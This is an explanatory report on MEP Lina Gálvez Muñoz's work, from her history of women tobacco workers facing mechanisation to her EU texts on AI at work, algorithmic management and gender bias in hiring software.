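# Lina Gálvez Muñoz on artificial intelligence, work and gender bias in EU policy

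## Who is Lina Gálvez Muñoz, and how does she see technology, work and care as an economic historian?

Lina Gálvez Muñoz is a Spanish economic historian and politician. She has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019 for the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group, and has chaired Parliament's Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality (FEMM) since July 2024. In 2020 she drafted the employment committee's opinion on AI ethics. By then she had spent more than two decades studying women's work, starting in the archives of a tobacco factory. She has since worked on software that manages workers and on gender bias in automated systems.

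Gálvez Muñoz studied geography and history at the University of Seville and earned her doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence. Her thesis, *Familia y mercado* (1998), was about gender in the industrialisation of Seville's tobacco factory. Her CV lists posts at Reading, the University of Seville and Carlos III in Madrid before Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, where she was vice-rector for postgraduate studies from 2007 to 2012. A 2018 report lists her rank there as *catedrática* (full professor), but her CV lists it as *profesora titular*, one grade lower. In 2018 and 2019 she was minister for knowledge, research and universities in the regional government of Andalusia.

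In her first term in Brussels (2019–2024), she was a vice-chair of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), a full member of FEMM and a substitute on the Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (EMPL). She remains a member of ITRE. In both terms she has also sat on the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of MEPs that commissions studies and events for Parliament.

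### What a member can do to a law

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, normally have to agree on one text. Inside Parliament, a proposal goes to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur to draft its position and steer it to a vote. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal and negotiates for them. Any member can table amendments in committee, but an amendment reaches the law only if it survives the votes in Parliament and then negotiations with the Council. A second committee may send the first an opinion, which the first may ignore. Gálvez's page on the European Parliament's website lists one that she drafted for the FEMM committee in March 2026, on the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034. Parliament can also pass an own-initiative resolution, stating a position or asking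 the Commission to propose a law. The Commission can decline such a request if it gives reasons. Only the finished law binds anyone outside Parliament. A regulation applies directly, while a directive obliges governments to write its aims into national law.

### Women and machines in the tobacco monopoly

Tobacco was a state monopoly in Spain, and in 1887 the Treasury leased its management to a private firm, the Compañía Arrendataria de Tabacos (CAT), which ran it until 1945. In *Género y cambio tecnológico* (2000), which won the Ramón Carande Prize for economic history, Gálvez Muñoz asked how women's labour affected the firm's modernisation. The CAT was the country's largest industrial employer in 1887. Over the next six decades it mechanised the workshops and shed almost 70 per cent of its workers, with no apparent upheaval. She explained this by the qualities employers attributed to women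 workers: they cost less, they joined unions late or seldom, and above all their hours were flexible. She concluded that these qualities were essential to explaining the firm's labour system and the returns on its management, which she considered political even more than economic.

Her earlier article on the Seville factory alone, *Breadwinning Patterns and Family Exogenous Factors* (1997), shows more clearly how that worked on the shop floor. She built a database of 3,000 workers from personnel files and other factory records, matched it to the 1924 municipal census for the working-class district of Triana, and added newspapers, literature and interviews. The factory records were essential because the census takers had recorded tobacco work as the occupation of only a quarter of the women she could identify as tobacco workers. The 1900 national census counted 3,112 women in industry in all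 of Seville, at a time when this one factory employed more than 4,000.

The women (*cigarreras*) did all the production work by hand. They sat around tables in groups of six to ten and earned piece rates. Work officially started between eight and ten in the morning, but many came after eleven, once they had cooked, cleaned and dressed the children. Babies slept in cradles supplied by the factory, and older daughters minded them while learning the trade. In 1896, the women went on strike when the CAT tried to bar the door after eleven. The men (*tabaqueros*) looked after the building and machinery, working fixed hours for fixed wages.

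The company could not easily replace these women with machines. Under its contract it could dismiss no more than a quarter of the staff. Local politicians and shopkeepers sided with the workers in any dispute, smokers were slow to accept machine-made cigarettes, and in 1885 the women had wrecked the factory over a false rumour that cigarette machines were coming. So the CAT hired no new cigarreras in Seville for more than twenty years, and after that it hired them only in 1909–1912 and 1922–1925, mainly for the new mechanised workshops. Between 1896 and 1944, the number of cigarreras at the factory fell from 5,238 to 365, while the number of tabaqueros rose from 99 to 191.

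The company's arrangement with its women workers allowed for absence. The absence rate was around 20 per cent early in the lease, fell to about 10 per cent after the First World War and rose to nearly 30 per cent in the 1930s, mostly in line with the company's production needs. Women were paid by the piece, so those who stayed at home cost the company little, and a large, skilled and loosely attached workforce let it adjust output while it introduced machines. As Gálvez Muñoz put it, the company rewarded men with money, for their supposed role as breadwinners, and women with time, for the housework.

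After mechanisation, the women who stayed had less skilled work and less control over it. The key job in the workshop became that of the mechanic, and mechanics were men. Younger women in the machine rooms had to arrive on time and wear a uniform, while older women kept their loose hours in manual workshops that the company was letting die out. Gálvez compared this with the United States, where the skilled cigar makers had been men. Full mechanisation there, with much the same machinery, replaced those men with women instead of eliminating women's jobs, though control again went to male mechanics.

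In 1909, the same women who had rioted against machines asked for them. Management had indicated that it would admit apprentices only if it could also introduce mechanised workshops, and the cigarreras wanted places for their daughters. They put keeping factory jobs in the family ahead of protecting their craft, and eventually lost both.

She therefore rejected the usual account of the change as painless. There had been no mass dismissals, but historians who looked only at individual workers had missed what happened to households. She compared the women's pay with the likely earnings of a sample of 400 husbands, 42 per cent of them day labourers, and estimated that between 47 and 72 per cent of married cigarreras earned more than their husbands. A retired labour inspector told her that being a cigarrera's husband "was a profession". The hiring freeze ended that kind of family within about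 two generations and pushed the factory's households towards relying on a male breadwinner. Even at the height of the earlier arrangement, the women had done the housework on top of their paid work, with help from female relatives and neighbours, and their husbands had not taken it over.

The staff numbers and hiring dates are reliable because they come straight from the factory's books. The breadwinner estimate is less certain, and its range is wide because it depends on how many days a week one assumes the husbands worked. When she wrote, nobody had studied family earnings at the other Spanish factories, and in A Coruña the women's pay seems to have supplemented the family income. In a regression in the article, the period of hiring predicts a woman's length of service and her husband's occupation does not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a woman hired in 1923 had far fewer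 years to serve before 1945 than one hired in 1880. Her claim that such a gradual transition would have been impossible with a male workforce is a counterfactual, which the American comparison makes plausible but can't prove.

### Unpaid care, time and robots

Her research continued to focus on working hours and housework. She was a visiting professor at Oxford's Centre for Time Use Research in 2015, edited a book on the care economy (the paid and unpaid work of looking after people and households) in 2016, and co-wrote a 2020 article on "time poverty" in Spain.

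She connected these interests to automation in two pieces for a wider public. One, *Historical and gender perspectives in the debate on robotization in employment*, appeared on OpenMind, an essay site run by the Spanish bank BBVA. In it she disputes the prediction that robots will leave too little work to go round. She argues that technological change has always destroyed some jobs and created others, though the people who lose the old jobs often don't get the new ones, and that over the long run it has also shortened working hours. Time-use surveys still show hours falling, yet people report having less time. She attributes this largely to unequal positions in the labour market and to how much say people have over their own schedules. A worker on a zero-hours contract, for example, may work few hours and still be unable to plan a week.

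Her second reply is that the forecasters leave out unpaid care. Rich countries are ageing and women are unlikely to leave the labour market again, so somebody will have to do a great deal of care work. Families could do it, but men do not take their share and irregular shifts make it harder for anyone. Public services could do part of it, but she thinks austerity and increasingly regressive tax laws stand in the way. The market already provides care in most rich countries, but those jobs remain precarious because women used to do the work for nothing. Robots might do some of it, as trials in Japan suggest, but she thinks care has a human side that machines cannot supply "yet". Care could therefore become a large source of satisfying jobs, provided economists begin to count it as work.

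The other piece is a chapter on robots and employment for the Observatorio de Desigualdad de Andalucía (2018), a network of charities, unions and academics that studies inequality in the region. She is warier here, warning that people may find it convenient to blame robots for insecurity that decades of economic policy produced. She concludes from history that the effects of new technology fall unevenly across sectors and regions and between capital and labour, and that who gains depends on who holds power. She adopts the common view that machines were then weakest at perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Generative AI has since made the claim about creative intelligence considerably weaker, but her case for care relies more on social intelligence.

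The argument leads to mixed forecasts for Andalusia. Low wages should slow automation, but clerical work and catering, both common in the region, are among the jobs most at risk. Jobs caring for an ageing population, including pensioners who move there from the rest of Europe, look safer. Women might gain because they work more in jobs that need social skills, or lose because men dominate the technical ones. Gálvez expects women to lose overall if the distribution of power stays the same, and to fare better if governments put care at the centre of economic policy.

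She also argues against universal basic income, then the most popular proposed response to automation. She says it would keep people alive and buying things without changing who holds power, and would give governments an excuse to shrink public services, on which women and poorer people depend most. It might also draw women out of paid work. She presents this effect as well known but cites no study for it in the chapter's published summary, and it would depend largely on the size of the payment and what it replaced.

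In these two pieces she herself uses history to discuss automation, drawing on the history of technological change in general. She does not mention the cigarreras in the article or the chapter summary, and she writes about robots and digitalisation without naming AI.

### Care and pay in her parliamentary files

Several of Gálvez Muñoz's files in Parliament deal with the same subjects. She lists herself as rapporteur for a non-binding own-initiative report on women's poverty in Europe. She also drafted FEMM's opinion on the directive on adequate minimum wages. The directive became law in 2022, but her opinion was advice to the committee in charge of it.

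Most recently she was shadow rapporteur on a joint EMPL and FEMM report on the gender pay and pension gap, dated 19 February 2026. Its full title includes a call for guidelines on "fairer remuneration of work in female-dominated sectors", which is close to her earlier complaint that care stays cheap because women once did it for free. But a shadow rapporteur negotiates over a text that someone else drafts, so the report's wording is weaker evidence of her own views than her articles are.

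### "El gran reseteo"

In February 2026 she returned to long-run history in a polemical essay for the Spanish magazine *Tinta Libre*, "Regreso al futuro. El gran reseteo", which appeared in English as Social Europe's *Back to the Future* (2026). She argues that Western elites accepted welfare states after 1945 because of the memory of the war and fear of the Soviet alternative. One of the flaws of this bargain was that it left relations between the sexes unchanged. In her account, those elites dismantled it from the 1970s, beginning with the end of the dollar's convertibility into gold in 1971 and the deregulation of the 1980s. The resulting discontent created an opportunity for fascism and led to what she calls "fascist capitalism".

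In the essay, Gálvez discusses technology in terms of the private ownership of the internet and social media algorithms that reward polarisation and hatred. She does not discuss automation, AI at work or the tobacco factories. The essay is very broad as history, and she makes little attempt to weigh one cause against another. Its underlying view is one she had already expressed in 2018, when she wrote that whether technology improves people's lives depends on the structures of power in a society. She argues much the same about inequality and the far right, which she describes as political projects backed by identifiable interests that other people can defeat.

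## What has she asked for on AI and algorithmic management at work?

The main text on AI at work under Gálvez Muñoz's name is an opinion that the employment committee (EMPL) adopted on 7 September 2020, with her as rapporteur. The legal affairs committee was preparing to ask the Commission for a law on the ethics of AI, and EMPL advised it on what such a law should do for workers.

The opinion passed by 46 votes to 6, with one abstention. The European Parliament's roll call shows that supporters ranged from the radical left to four members of the conservative ECR group, including former Polish prime minister Beata Szydło. All six opponents belonged to the far-right Identity and Democracy group. Gálvez accepted a lot of wording from other members while building that majority, so the opinion only partly shows what she would have written alone.

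### The committee's demands

The committee wanted a risk assessment before anyone develops or installs an AI system for use at work. The assessment would cover fundamental rights, working conditions, health and safety, discrimination and wider social consequences. The committee did not specify who should carry it out. Managers would consult workers and their representatives "right from the start" of the decision, and trade unions and employers would keep monitoring the system together in each company. Public authorities would have access to all information about the training data, the statistical models and the evidence that the results are valid.

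Much of what she has asked for concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, direct, monitor, assess or dismiss workers. Employers using AI in hiring or other personnel decisions would have to tell applicants and workers in writing and explain how to request a human review that could reverse the result. Humans would always stay in control, and AI decisions would be accountable, contestable and, "where relevant", reversible.

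The committee was vaguer about surveillance. It warned that AI can lead to illegal monitoring and contribute to burnout. It wanted workplace systems to respect workers' privacy and dignity but named no practice that employers should stop. It asked the Commission and the social partners only to examine whether workplace data needs special rules.

The committee's economic demands are closer to what Gálvez had written about robots in 2018. It wanted productivity gains from AI to go to the workforce and society as well as to owners and shareholders, especially where they led to job losses, but it proposed no mechanism for sharing them. Companies that deploy AI would be responsible for retraining all the employees concerned, and governments would work out how to keep social security stable if revenue from taxes and contributions fell. The committee also insisted that neither AI nor any law about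 it should affect the right to strike or to bargain collectively, using wording similar to a clause already in several EU labour directives.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose an employer's software rejects a woman's application for a warehouse job. If the opinion had been law, the system would have been assessed for discrimination before the company installed it, and management would have discussed it with the workforce, but not with applicants. She would have been told in writing that AI played a part in the selection and how to request a review. If she asked for one, a person would have reconsidered her application and could have reversed the rejection. If she suspected bias, a public authority could have examined the data behind the system.

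The opinion sets no deadline for the review, so the job might be gone by the time a rejected applicant wins. It also does not require the reviewer to have any particular training or independence, or the employer to explain the rejection.

A job applicant already had some protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. But if a recruiter glances at the software's ranking and clicks "reject", the employer can argue that a human decided. EMPL's written notice would have applied much more widely, whenever a company used AI in recruitment. Its right to a review still referred to "an automated decision", so employers could have made the same argument there.

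### What other groups changed

The safeguards that would help this applicant most came from the Greens. Petra De Sutter proposed an amendment on written notice and human review for job applicants (listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Petra DE SUTTER related to 2020/2012(INL)*). The committee adopted it in nearly the same words and extended it to existing workers and other personnel decisions. De Sutter also proposed most of the passage on burnout and fatigue.

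Parltrack, a site that republishes parliamentary records, runs deleted and inserted words together, so parts of Gálvez's draft are uncertain. Several of its sentences are intact, because members only added to them. The draft was short. Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Sylvie BRUNET related to 2020/2012(INL)* covers changes to six numbered paragraphs, whereas the adopted opinion has 22. Brunet, a member of the liberal Renew group, was responsible for much of the language on innovation and proportionality.

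In the most important change, the committee dropped Gálvez's direct request for a law on workplace AI, which she was still voting for five years later. She had called for "a legislative framework on the ethical aspects of AI applications in the workplace". The committee instead called for a European framework on AI ethics in general, with a "special focus on the world of work". It also wanted the framework to be proportionate and to avoid "hampering future innovation and job creation", a phrase from one of Brunet's amendments.

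She had also written that AI decisions "must be reversible". Brunet wanted to replace this with "adequate and sensible human oversight". In the compromise, humans must always be in control, but decisions need to be reversible only "where relevant". This weakens her wording, because an employer could dispute whether reversal is relevant in a given case.

Gálvez mostly kept her position on productivity gains. Brunet's amendment would have removed the reference to owners and shareholders and presented the gains as a matter of growth and competitiveness. The adopted text keeps the reference, adds that companies should profit too, and lists wages among the things that should improve. Her draft had required consultation before a system came into use, and the committee strengthened this to require it from the start of the decision.

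Competitiveness appears several times in the adopted opinion. Business-friendly groups raised it, but so did Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian Socialist, who saw fair competition as a reason to regulate. Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Elisabetta GUALMINI related to 2020/2012(INL)* records her argument that the lack of common EU rules on workplace AI could distort the market.

### Data ownership and the 65 per cent

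One of the opinion's two weak claims is that workers are "the owners of their data", even after they leave the job. EU law gives people rights over data about them, but it does not treat that data as property. The civil liberties committee described these rights more accurately in its opinion on the same file, as rights to object to profiling, to control one's data and to obtain an explanation of an automated decision. For example, a former employee can ask for a copy of her file, but she cannot make the company delete payroll records it must keep by law.

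Owning their data might also serve workers badly, since an employer could ask them to sign it away in the employment contract. Parliament later took a safer approach in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It argued that workers are rarely free to refuse, so their consent should not be a lawful basis for automated monitoring or decisions. It addressed access to data and the right to take it elsewhere, but did not mention ownership.

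The other weak claim is that an estimated 65 per cent of today's children will work in completely new types of job. This too came from Brunet, whose amendment cited a 2018 World Economic Forum report. The Forum had also used the figure in 2016, when it presented it as a popular estimate rather than its own finding. The estimate is hard to test, because a warehouse picker who takes instructions from software might count as having a new type of job or an old one, and children who started school in 2018 will mostly not look for work until the 2030s. Gálvez had been sceptical of sweeping forecasts about robots, and the case for retraining does not need this one.

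### The resolution of October 2020

Parliament adopted the legal affairs committee's text on 20 October 2020, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, and asked the Commission for a regulation. The European Parliament's official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), sets out the regulation's principles. Several match EMPL's demands: human control, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, safeguards against bias and a right to redress. EMPL had also wanted a certification system, and Parliament asked for a European certificate of ethical compliance, which a national body would issue after a compulsory assessment of high-risk technologies.

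None of the principles in the summary is specific to employment, and they leave out consulting workers, retraining them and sharing productivity gains. The overlap is also poor evidence of Gálvez's influence, because other committees had asked for much the same things. The civil liberties committee wanted explanations and clear liability, and the environment committee wanted safeguards against bias and a public list of high-risk uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act then classed many uses of AI in hiring and management as high-risk.

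### Platform work and the right to disconnect

The 2020 opinion also called for special attention to gig and platform work, such as food delivery jobs that people get through an app. EU law has since gone furthest in this area. The Platform Work Directive of October 2024, on which Gualmini led Parliament's negotiations, sets rules on transparency, data protection, human oversight and review, consultation, and health and safety. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also requires governments to presume that platform workers are employees when the facts indicate that the platform controls them.

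These rules resemble what EMPL wanted for everyone in 2020, but the ones on algorithmic management protect only people who work through platforms. For example, they cover a courier whose app cuts her off, but not a supermarket cashier whose shifts are generated by software.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) called on them to do so urgently. Until a country passes the directive into law, its workers cannot fully rely on the new rules, especially against a private company.

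The right to disconnect, which lets employees ignore work messages outside working hours, has made less progress. The 2020 opinion mentions it only among the concerns AI can raise, in wording that also appears in an amendment by Brunet. Parliament asked for a directive on it in January 2021, based on a report by Alex Agius Saliba, another Socialist. More than four years later, the European Trade Union Confederation complained in *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* that the Commission had left the directive out of its plans for 2026. The Commission has since consulted unions and employers about it separately. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), the results will feed into that Act, a wider package on working conditions.

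### The vote over one word

In 2025 Parliament returned to the idea in Gálvez's first draft, a law specifically on AI at work. The rapporteur was Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI* reported that EMPL approved his report on 11 November by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and asked for a directive.

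For the full Parliament's vote on 17 December, the EPP asked for separate votes on the word "legislative" in "legislative proposal". Parliament removed the word by 368 votes to 279 in the main text and by 374 to 278 in the annex, according to the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2025). The roll calls published by the European Parliament (2025) show that both times Gálvez voted to keep it and Buła voted to remove it from his own report. The resolution then passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Gálvez voted in favour, as did every other member of her group who took part.

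The result is ambiguous because Parliament still asked the Commission for "a proposal", but a majority had just refused to call it legislative. Parliament based the request on a treaty article that the EU uses to adopt directives on working conditions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought the vote was unlikely to break a deadlock inside the Commission over whether to include binding rules in the Quality Jobs Act.

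The annex is much more precise than the 2020 opinion. Employers would have to inform workers in writing about the systems they use, the data they collect and the effect on working conditions. They would also have to consult workers' representatives on new systems or updates that affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. Unlike the opinion, the annex bans specific practices. Employers could not process data on workers' emotions or brain activity, read most private messages, track people's location outside working hours or try to predict who will join a union.

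The rejected warehouse applicant would do better under this text. She would learn about any automated decision-making when she applied. A human would always have to make the hiring decision, and reviewers would need the training and authority to overrule the software. The bans would also protect her during recruitment. But Parliament gave "workers" the rights to an explanation and compensation, so she might still not learn why she was turned down.

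The resolution is weaker on economic issues than the opinion Gálvez steered. Parliament asked for an individual right to training and more money from the European Social Fund, but did not repeat the opinion's demand that companies deploying AI retrain everyone affected. It wanted the digital transition to benefit everyone, but did not mention owners and shareholders.

### Employers' objections

Before the December vote, Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, asked MEPs in *Algorithmic Management Workplace* to reject the report. Opponents of a new law usually argue that companies already have to follow the GDPR, the AI Act and health and safety rules, and that another layer would burden small firms most. Parliament included in its resolution the figure that 64 per cent of small and medium-sized firms consider regulation or paperwork their biggest problem, and asked the Commission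 to test the effects on competitiveness and small firms before proposing anything.

Buła had replied to such criticism in July 2025, telling members that his report was no "statement of mistrust of technology" and that a directive would not aim to "add layers of bureaucracy", Agence Europe reported. He wanted a clear legal framework for employers and basic guarantees for workers.

In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) respond more directly to the point about existing law. They argue that current rules do not cover every algorithmic management tool in ordinary jobs, and that a system can comply with data protection law while setting unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. This seems right, since data protection law mainly governs how a company handles information, not how hard it can make people work. They also cite an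 OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. This gives some support to the demand EMPL made in 2020, but three firms in a country with strong works councils are not enough to show that the same would happen across the EU.

Survey figures in the 2025 resolution give some support to both sides. In an OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers believed that algorithmic management improved their decisions, yet nearly two-thirds had concerns about the tools, such as unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. Fewer than half of employed people said their employer had informed them about the digital technologies it used, and only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation. Estimates of the share of companies using at least one form of algorithmic management run from a quarter to 80 per cent, so it is very uncertain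 how many a law would affect. The wide range suggests that researchers disagree about what counts as algorithmic management, and lawmakers would face the same problem in deciding whether the rules should cover simple scheduling software.

The Commission has consulted the social partners twice on the Quality Jobs Act. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first round (European Commission, 2026), and the second ran until 28 September 2026. Algorithmic management is one of five areas the Commission is considering. In late November, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December and that it would include a chapter on algorithmic management.

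## How does she say AI harms women, and what remedies does she back?

Gálvez Muñoz argues that AI software can carry old prejudices into new decisions. The 2020 EMPL opinion, published by the European Parliament, warns against "transforming analogue biases and prejudices into digital ones through algorithms". Her other main claim is that too few women work on AI, which in the committee's words keeps the digital sector on a "male-biased trajectory".

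These two sentences are probably closer to her own views than much of that opinion, because she reused both word for word in amendments to a 2021 resolution on women in science and technology (Parltrack, *Activities of Lina GÁLVEZ MUÑOZ related to 2019/2164(INI)*). She did not write all of those amendments alone. Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Rovana PLUMB related to 2019/2164(INI)* lists some of them under Plumb, another Socialist.

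She explained the second claim more fully in the European Platform of Women Scientists' *Interviews with Research Policy-Makers* (2021). She said science has treated men's experience as universal and made women's invisible. If men develop nearly all technology, half of society has no part in its design. On this view, bias can enter before anyone collects data, when people decide what to build and for whom.

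### How a hiring record becomes a ranking

She does not explain the technical steps behind the first claim, which are fairly simple. When a company wants software to shortlist applicants, developers train a model on its past hiring records. The model learns what successful applicants had in common and scores new ones accordingly. If managers used to prefer men, the model gives higher scores to CVs that look like men's.

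Deleting each applicant's sex from the records does not prevent this, because other details, such as a career break, part-time work or a women's sports team, can serve as proxies for it. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described an experimental tool that Amazon had trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers made it ignore that word, but they could not rule out that it would use other proxies, and the company dropped the project.

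In an invented example, 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and 100 people in each group could do it well. Forty per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have taken a career break, regardless of ability. The company's managers used to reject almost everyone with a break, so the software learns to shortlist capable people only if they have not had one. It picks 60 women (30 per cent) and 90 men (45 per cent), although nobody told it the applicants' sex. Without the rule about breaks, it would have picked 50 per cent of each group.

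The software in this example predicts the old managers' decisions, as its developers trained it to do, so an employer who checked only its accuracy would be satisfied. It could still be indirect discrimination under EU law, which is a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The employer would have to show that rejecting people with career breaks was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, so the case would largely depend on whether a break affects how well someone does the job.

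Records can also mislead by leaving women out. The Triana census, for example, omitted the work of most cigarreras, so a model trained on it would predict that few of these women had a trade. Gálvez does not make this comparison herself, but it fits her argument.

### The women missing from AI

In the EPWS interview, Gálvez said that women made up 18 per cent of ICT specialists in Europe and 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide. The European share has hardly changed. Eurostat put it at 19.5 per cent for 2024 in *ICT specialists in employment*.

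Zamfir (2026) gives other recent figures in *Women in STEM in the EU*, a briefing by Parliament's research service. Women were 22 per cent of scientists and engineers in high-technology sectors in 2024, compared with 41 per cent across the whole economy. They were slightly over 21 per cent of ICT graduates in 2023, and only 13 per cent in Spain. Among the engineers and researchers who develop the most advanced AI models, women were 17 per cent in Sweden and 15 per cent in Denmark, two countries with a strong record on gender equality.

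Gálvez worked on two non-binding resolutions about this shortage. According to Parltrack, she was the Socialists' shadow rapporteur for the resolution on women in science and technology, which Susana Solís Pérez of Renew drafted. Parliament adopted it by 546 votes to 35, with 100 abstentions. Gálvez had a smaller role in the other resolution, on the digital gender gap. Maria da Graça Carvalho of the EPP was rapporteur and another Socialist was shadow rapporteur, so Gálvez took part by tabling amendments. Parliament adopted that text in January 2021 by 598 votes to 45, with 40 abstentions.

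Many of her proposals for the second resolution, listed in Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Lina GÁLVEZ related to 2019/2168(INI)*, appear in the final text, the European Parliament's *Closing the digital gender gap* (2021). Parliament adopted the 22 per cent figure and her point that all-male founding teams received $92 of every $100 invested in European tech companies. It also accepted her requests for annual reports on diversity and pay in ICT companies, more use of data broken down by sex, and a minimum number of women researchers in ICT projects.

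Gálvez wanted the Commission and governments to "discriminate positively" in favour of gender-balanced companies when distributing European funds. Under Parliament's more cautious final text, they are to make it easier for companies that "take into account gender balance criteria" to receive funds, a condition a company might meet without employing many women. Her proposal that public bodies buy ICT services from gender-balanced suppliers was weakened less, though it appears only as one of a long list of suggested measures.

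### Education and care

Most of her amendments on science and technology aimed to get more girls into these fields. She proposed career guidance, apprenticeships, mentoring and better internet access for girls in remote areas. One amendment cites a survey in which fewer than 3 per cent of teenage girls in EU countries wanted to be working in ICT at age 30. She blames stereotypes, including those held by parents and teachers, for much of this lack of interest.

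Researchers disagree about how far stereotypes explain the gap. Zamfir describes a "gender-equality paradox", in which richer and more equal countries often have larger gaps in these subjects, though other researchers dispute it. One explanation is that girls in those countries are freer to follow their interests, while girls in poorer countries choose technical careers for the money. Another is that many girls who are good at maths are even better at reading and build on that instead. If either explanation is right, campaigns against stereotypes will achieve less than Gálvez hopes.

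In the EPWS interview she also called for a "third transition", alongside the green and digital ones, to a fairer sharing of care, and described men as an "unexplored potential for care". In a March 2025 speech (available in translation on the website of the Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party), she welcomed the Commission's plan to attract women to science and technology, but said that boys and men should also enter professions dominated by women. This part of her programme comes most directly from her earlier research, and in the invented example it would address the reason women have more career breaks.

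Education would do less for the women in that example. If twice as many equally qualified women applied, the software would shortlist 120 of them for interviews instead of 60, but each woman's chance would still be only 30 per cent.

### Would more diverse teams build fairer software?

EMPL wanted women, young people, people of colour and people with disabilities to take part in developing AI. Someone on a more diverse team might notice that rejecting people with career breaks would hurt women, but the best experiment on the subject gives this idea only limited support.

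Cowgill, Dell'Acqua, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, had about 400 AI engineers build software to predict people's maths performance. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and knowledge of AI ethics. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

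This suggests that a company with poor data can't fix its software just by hiring more women to work on it. But the engineers all had the same task, so the experiment did not test whether women would choose to build different products, which is closer to what Gálvez argues. The case for letting women into well-paid jobs also doesn't depend on whether they make the software less biased.

In its resolution on the digital gender gap, Parliament made a stronger claim about design, that developers are mostly men "and the users mainly women". This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement in the same resolution that women use the internet less often than men. The quoted phrase does not appear in Gálvez's amendments.

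### Language models do not always favour men

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to assess CVs without training it on their own hiring records. Researchers usually test such models by changing only the name or stated sex on an application. Three studies from 2025 had different results.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that these biases could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

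Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, found a larger preference for women when models had to choose between two people. He gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman about 57 per cent of the time. When they rated CVs one at a time, the difference was negligible. Most models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

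Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found the opposite in *Who Gets the Callback?* Using 332,044 real job advertisements, they asked several mid-sized open-source models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. The models recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in those associated with women, the kind of stereotyping Gálvez warns about.

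The direction of the bias depends on the model, the job and how someone asks the question. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. Gálvez is right that software can reproduce stereotypes, but it would be wrong to assume that every hiring tool disadvantages women.

The studies also leave out the problem in the invented example, because two CVs that differ only in the name have the same career breaks. A model could treat every such pair equally and still reject far more women than men, because women's real CVs contain breaks more often.

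### Can software reduce bias?

Supporters of hiring software argue that human recruiters are biased too, and EMPL agreed. The committee warned of biased algorithms in recruitment in its 2020 opinion, but wrote in the same paragraph that AI could help personnel departments in "preventing human bias". Software does have one advantage here, since a company can rerun it on thousands of applications with one detail changed, which it can't do with a manager.

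In the invented example, though, the software is no fairer than the managers it learned from, and may be worse. A manager might make an exception for a woman who explained her career break, but the software would apply the same rule to everyone. If many employers bought the same product, the same women could lose out at all of them.

The sensible test is therefore to compare a tool with the hiring process it would replace, and to check its results as well as its data. EMPL's risk assessment and its demand that authorities have access to the data covered part of this. But EMPL did not ask employers to compare selection rates for women and men, which is the simplest way to find the problem in the example. An inspector who looked only at the data might miss the problem, because the data would not mention sex.

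As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. In the example, the ratio is two-thirds. The EU has no equivalent threshold, and a low ratio would not prove discrimination, since the applicants might differ in ways that matter for the job. The comparison also requires knowing the applicants' sex, so a company that deletes this information to be fair may make bias harder to detect.

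An audit also has to check for bias against either sex, because EU equality law protects men as well as women, apart from limited room for positive action. An employer therefore could not defend a tool like those in Rozado's study by saying that it helped women. Gálvez's texts on AI do not discuss possible bias against men. The AI Act now sets duties on data and bias for hiring systems.

### What she has emphasised as chair of FEMM

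Since July 2024 Gálvez has talked less about biased hiring software and more about public money and violence against women online. Soler and Iraola Iribarren (2024) interviewed her for Euronews shortly after her election as chair, in *Don’t endorse male-dominated EU Commission, leading MEP warns Parliament*. She expected most public money to go to the green and digital transitions and to benefit mainly men.

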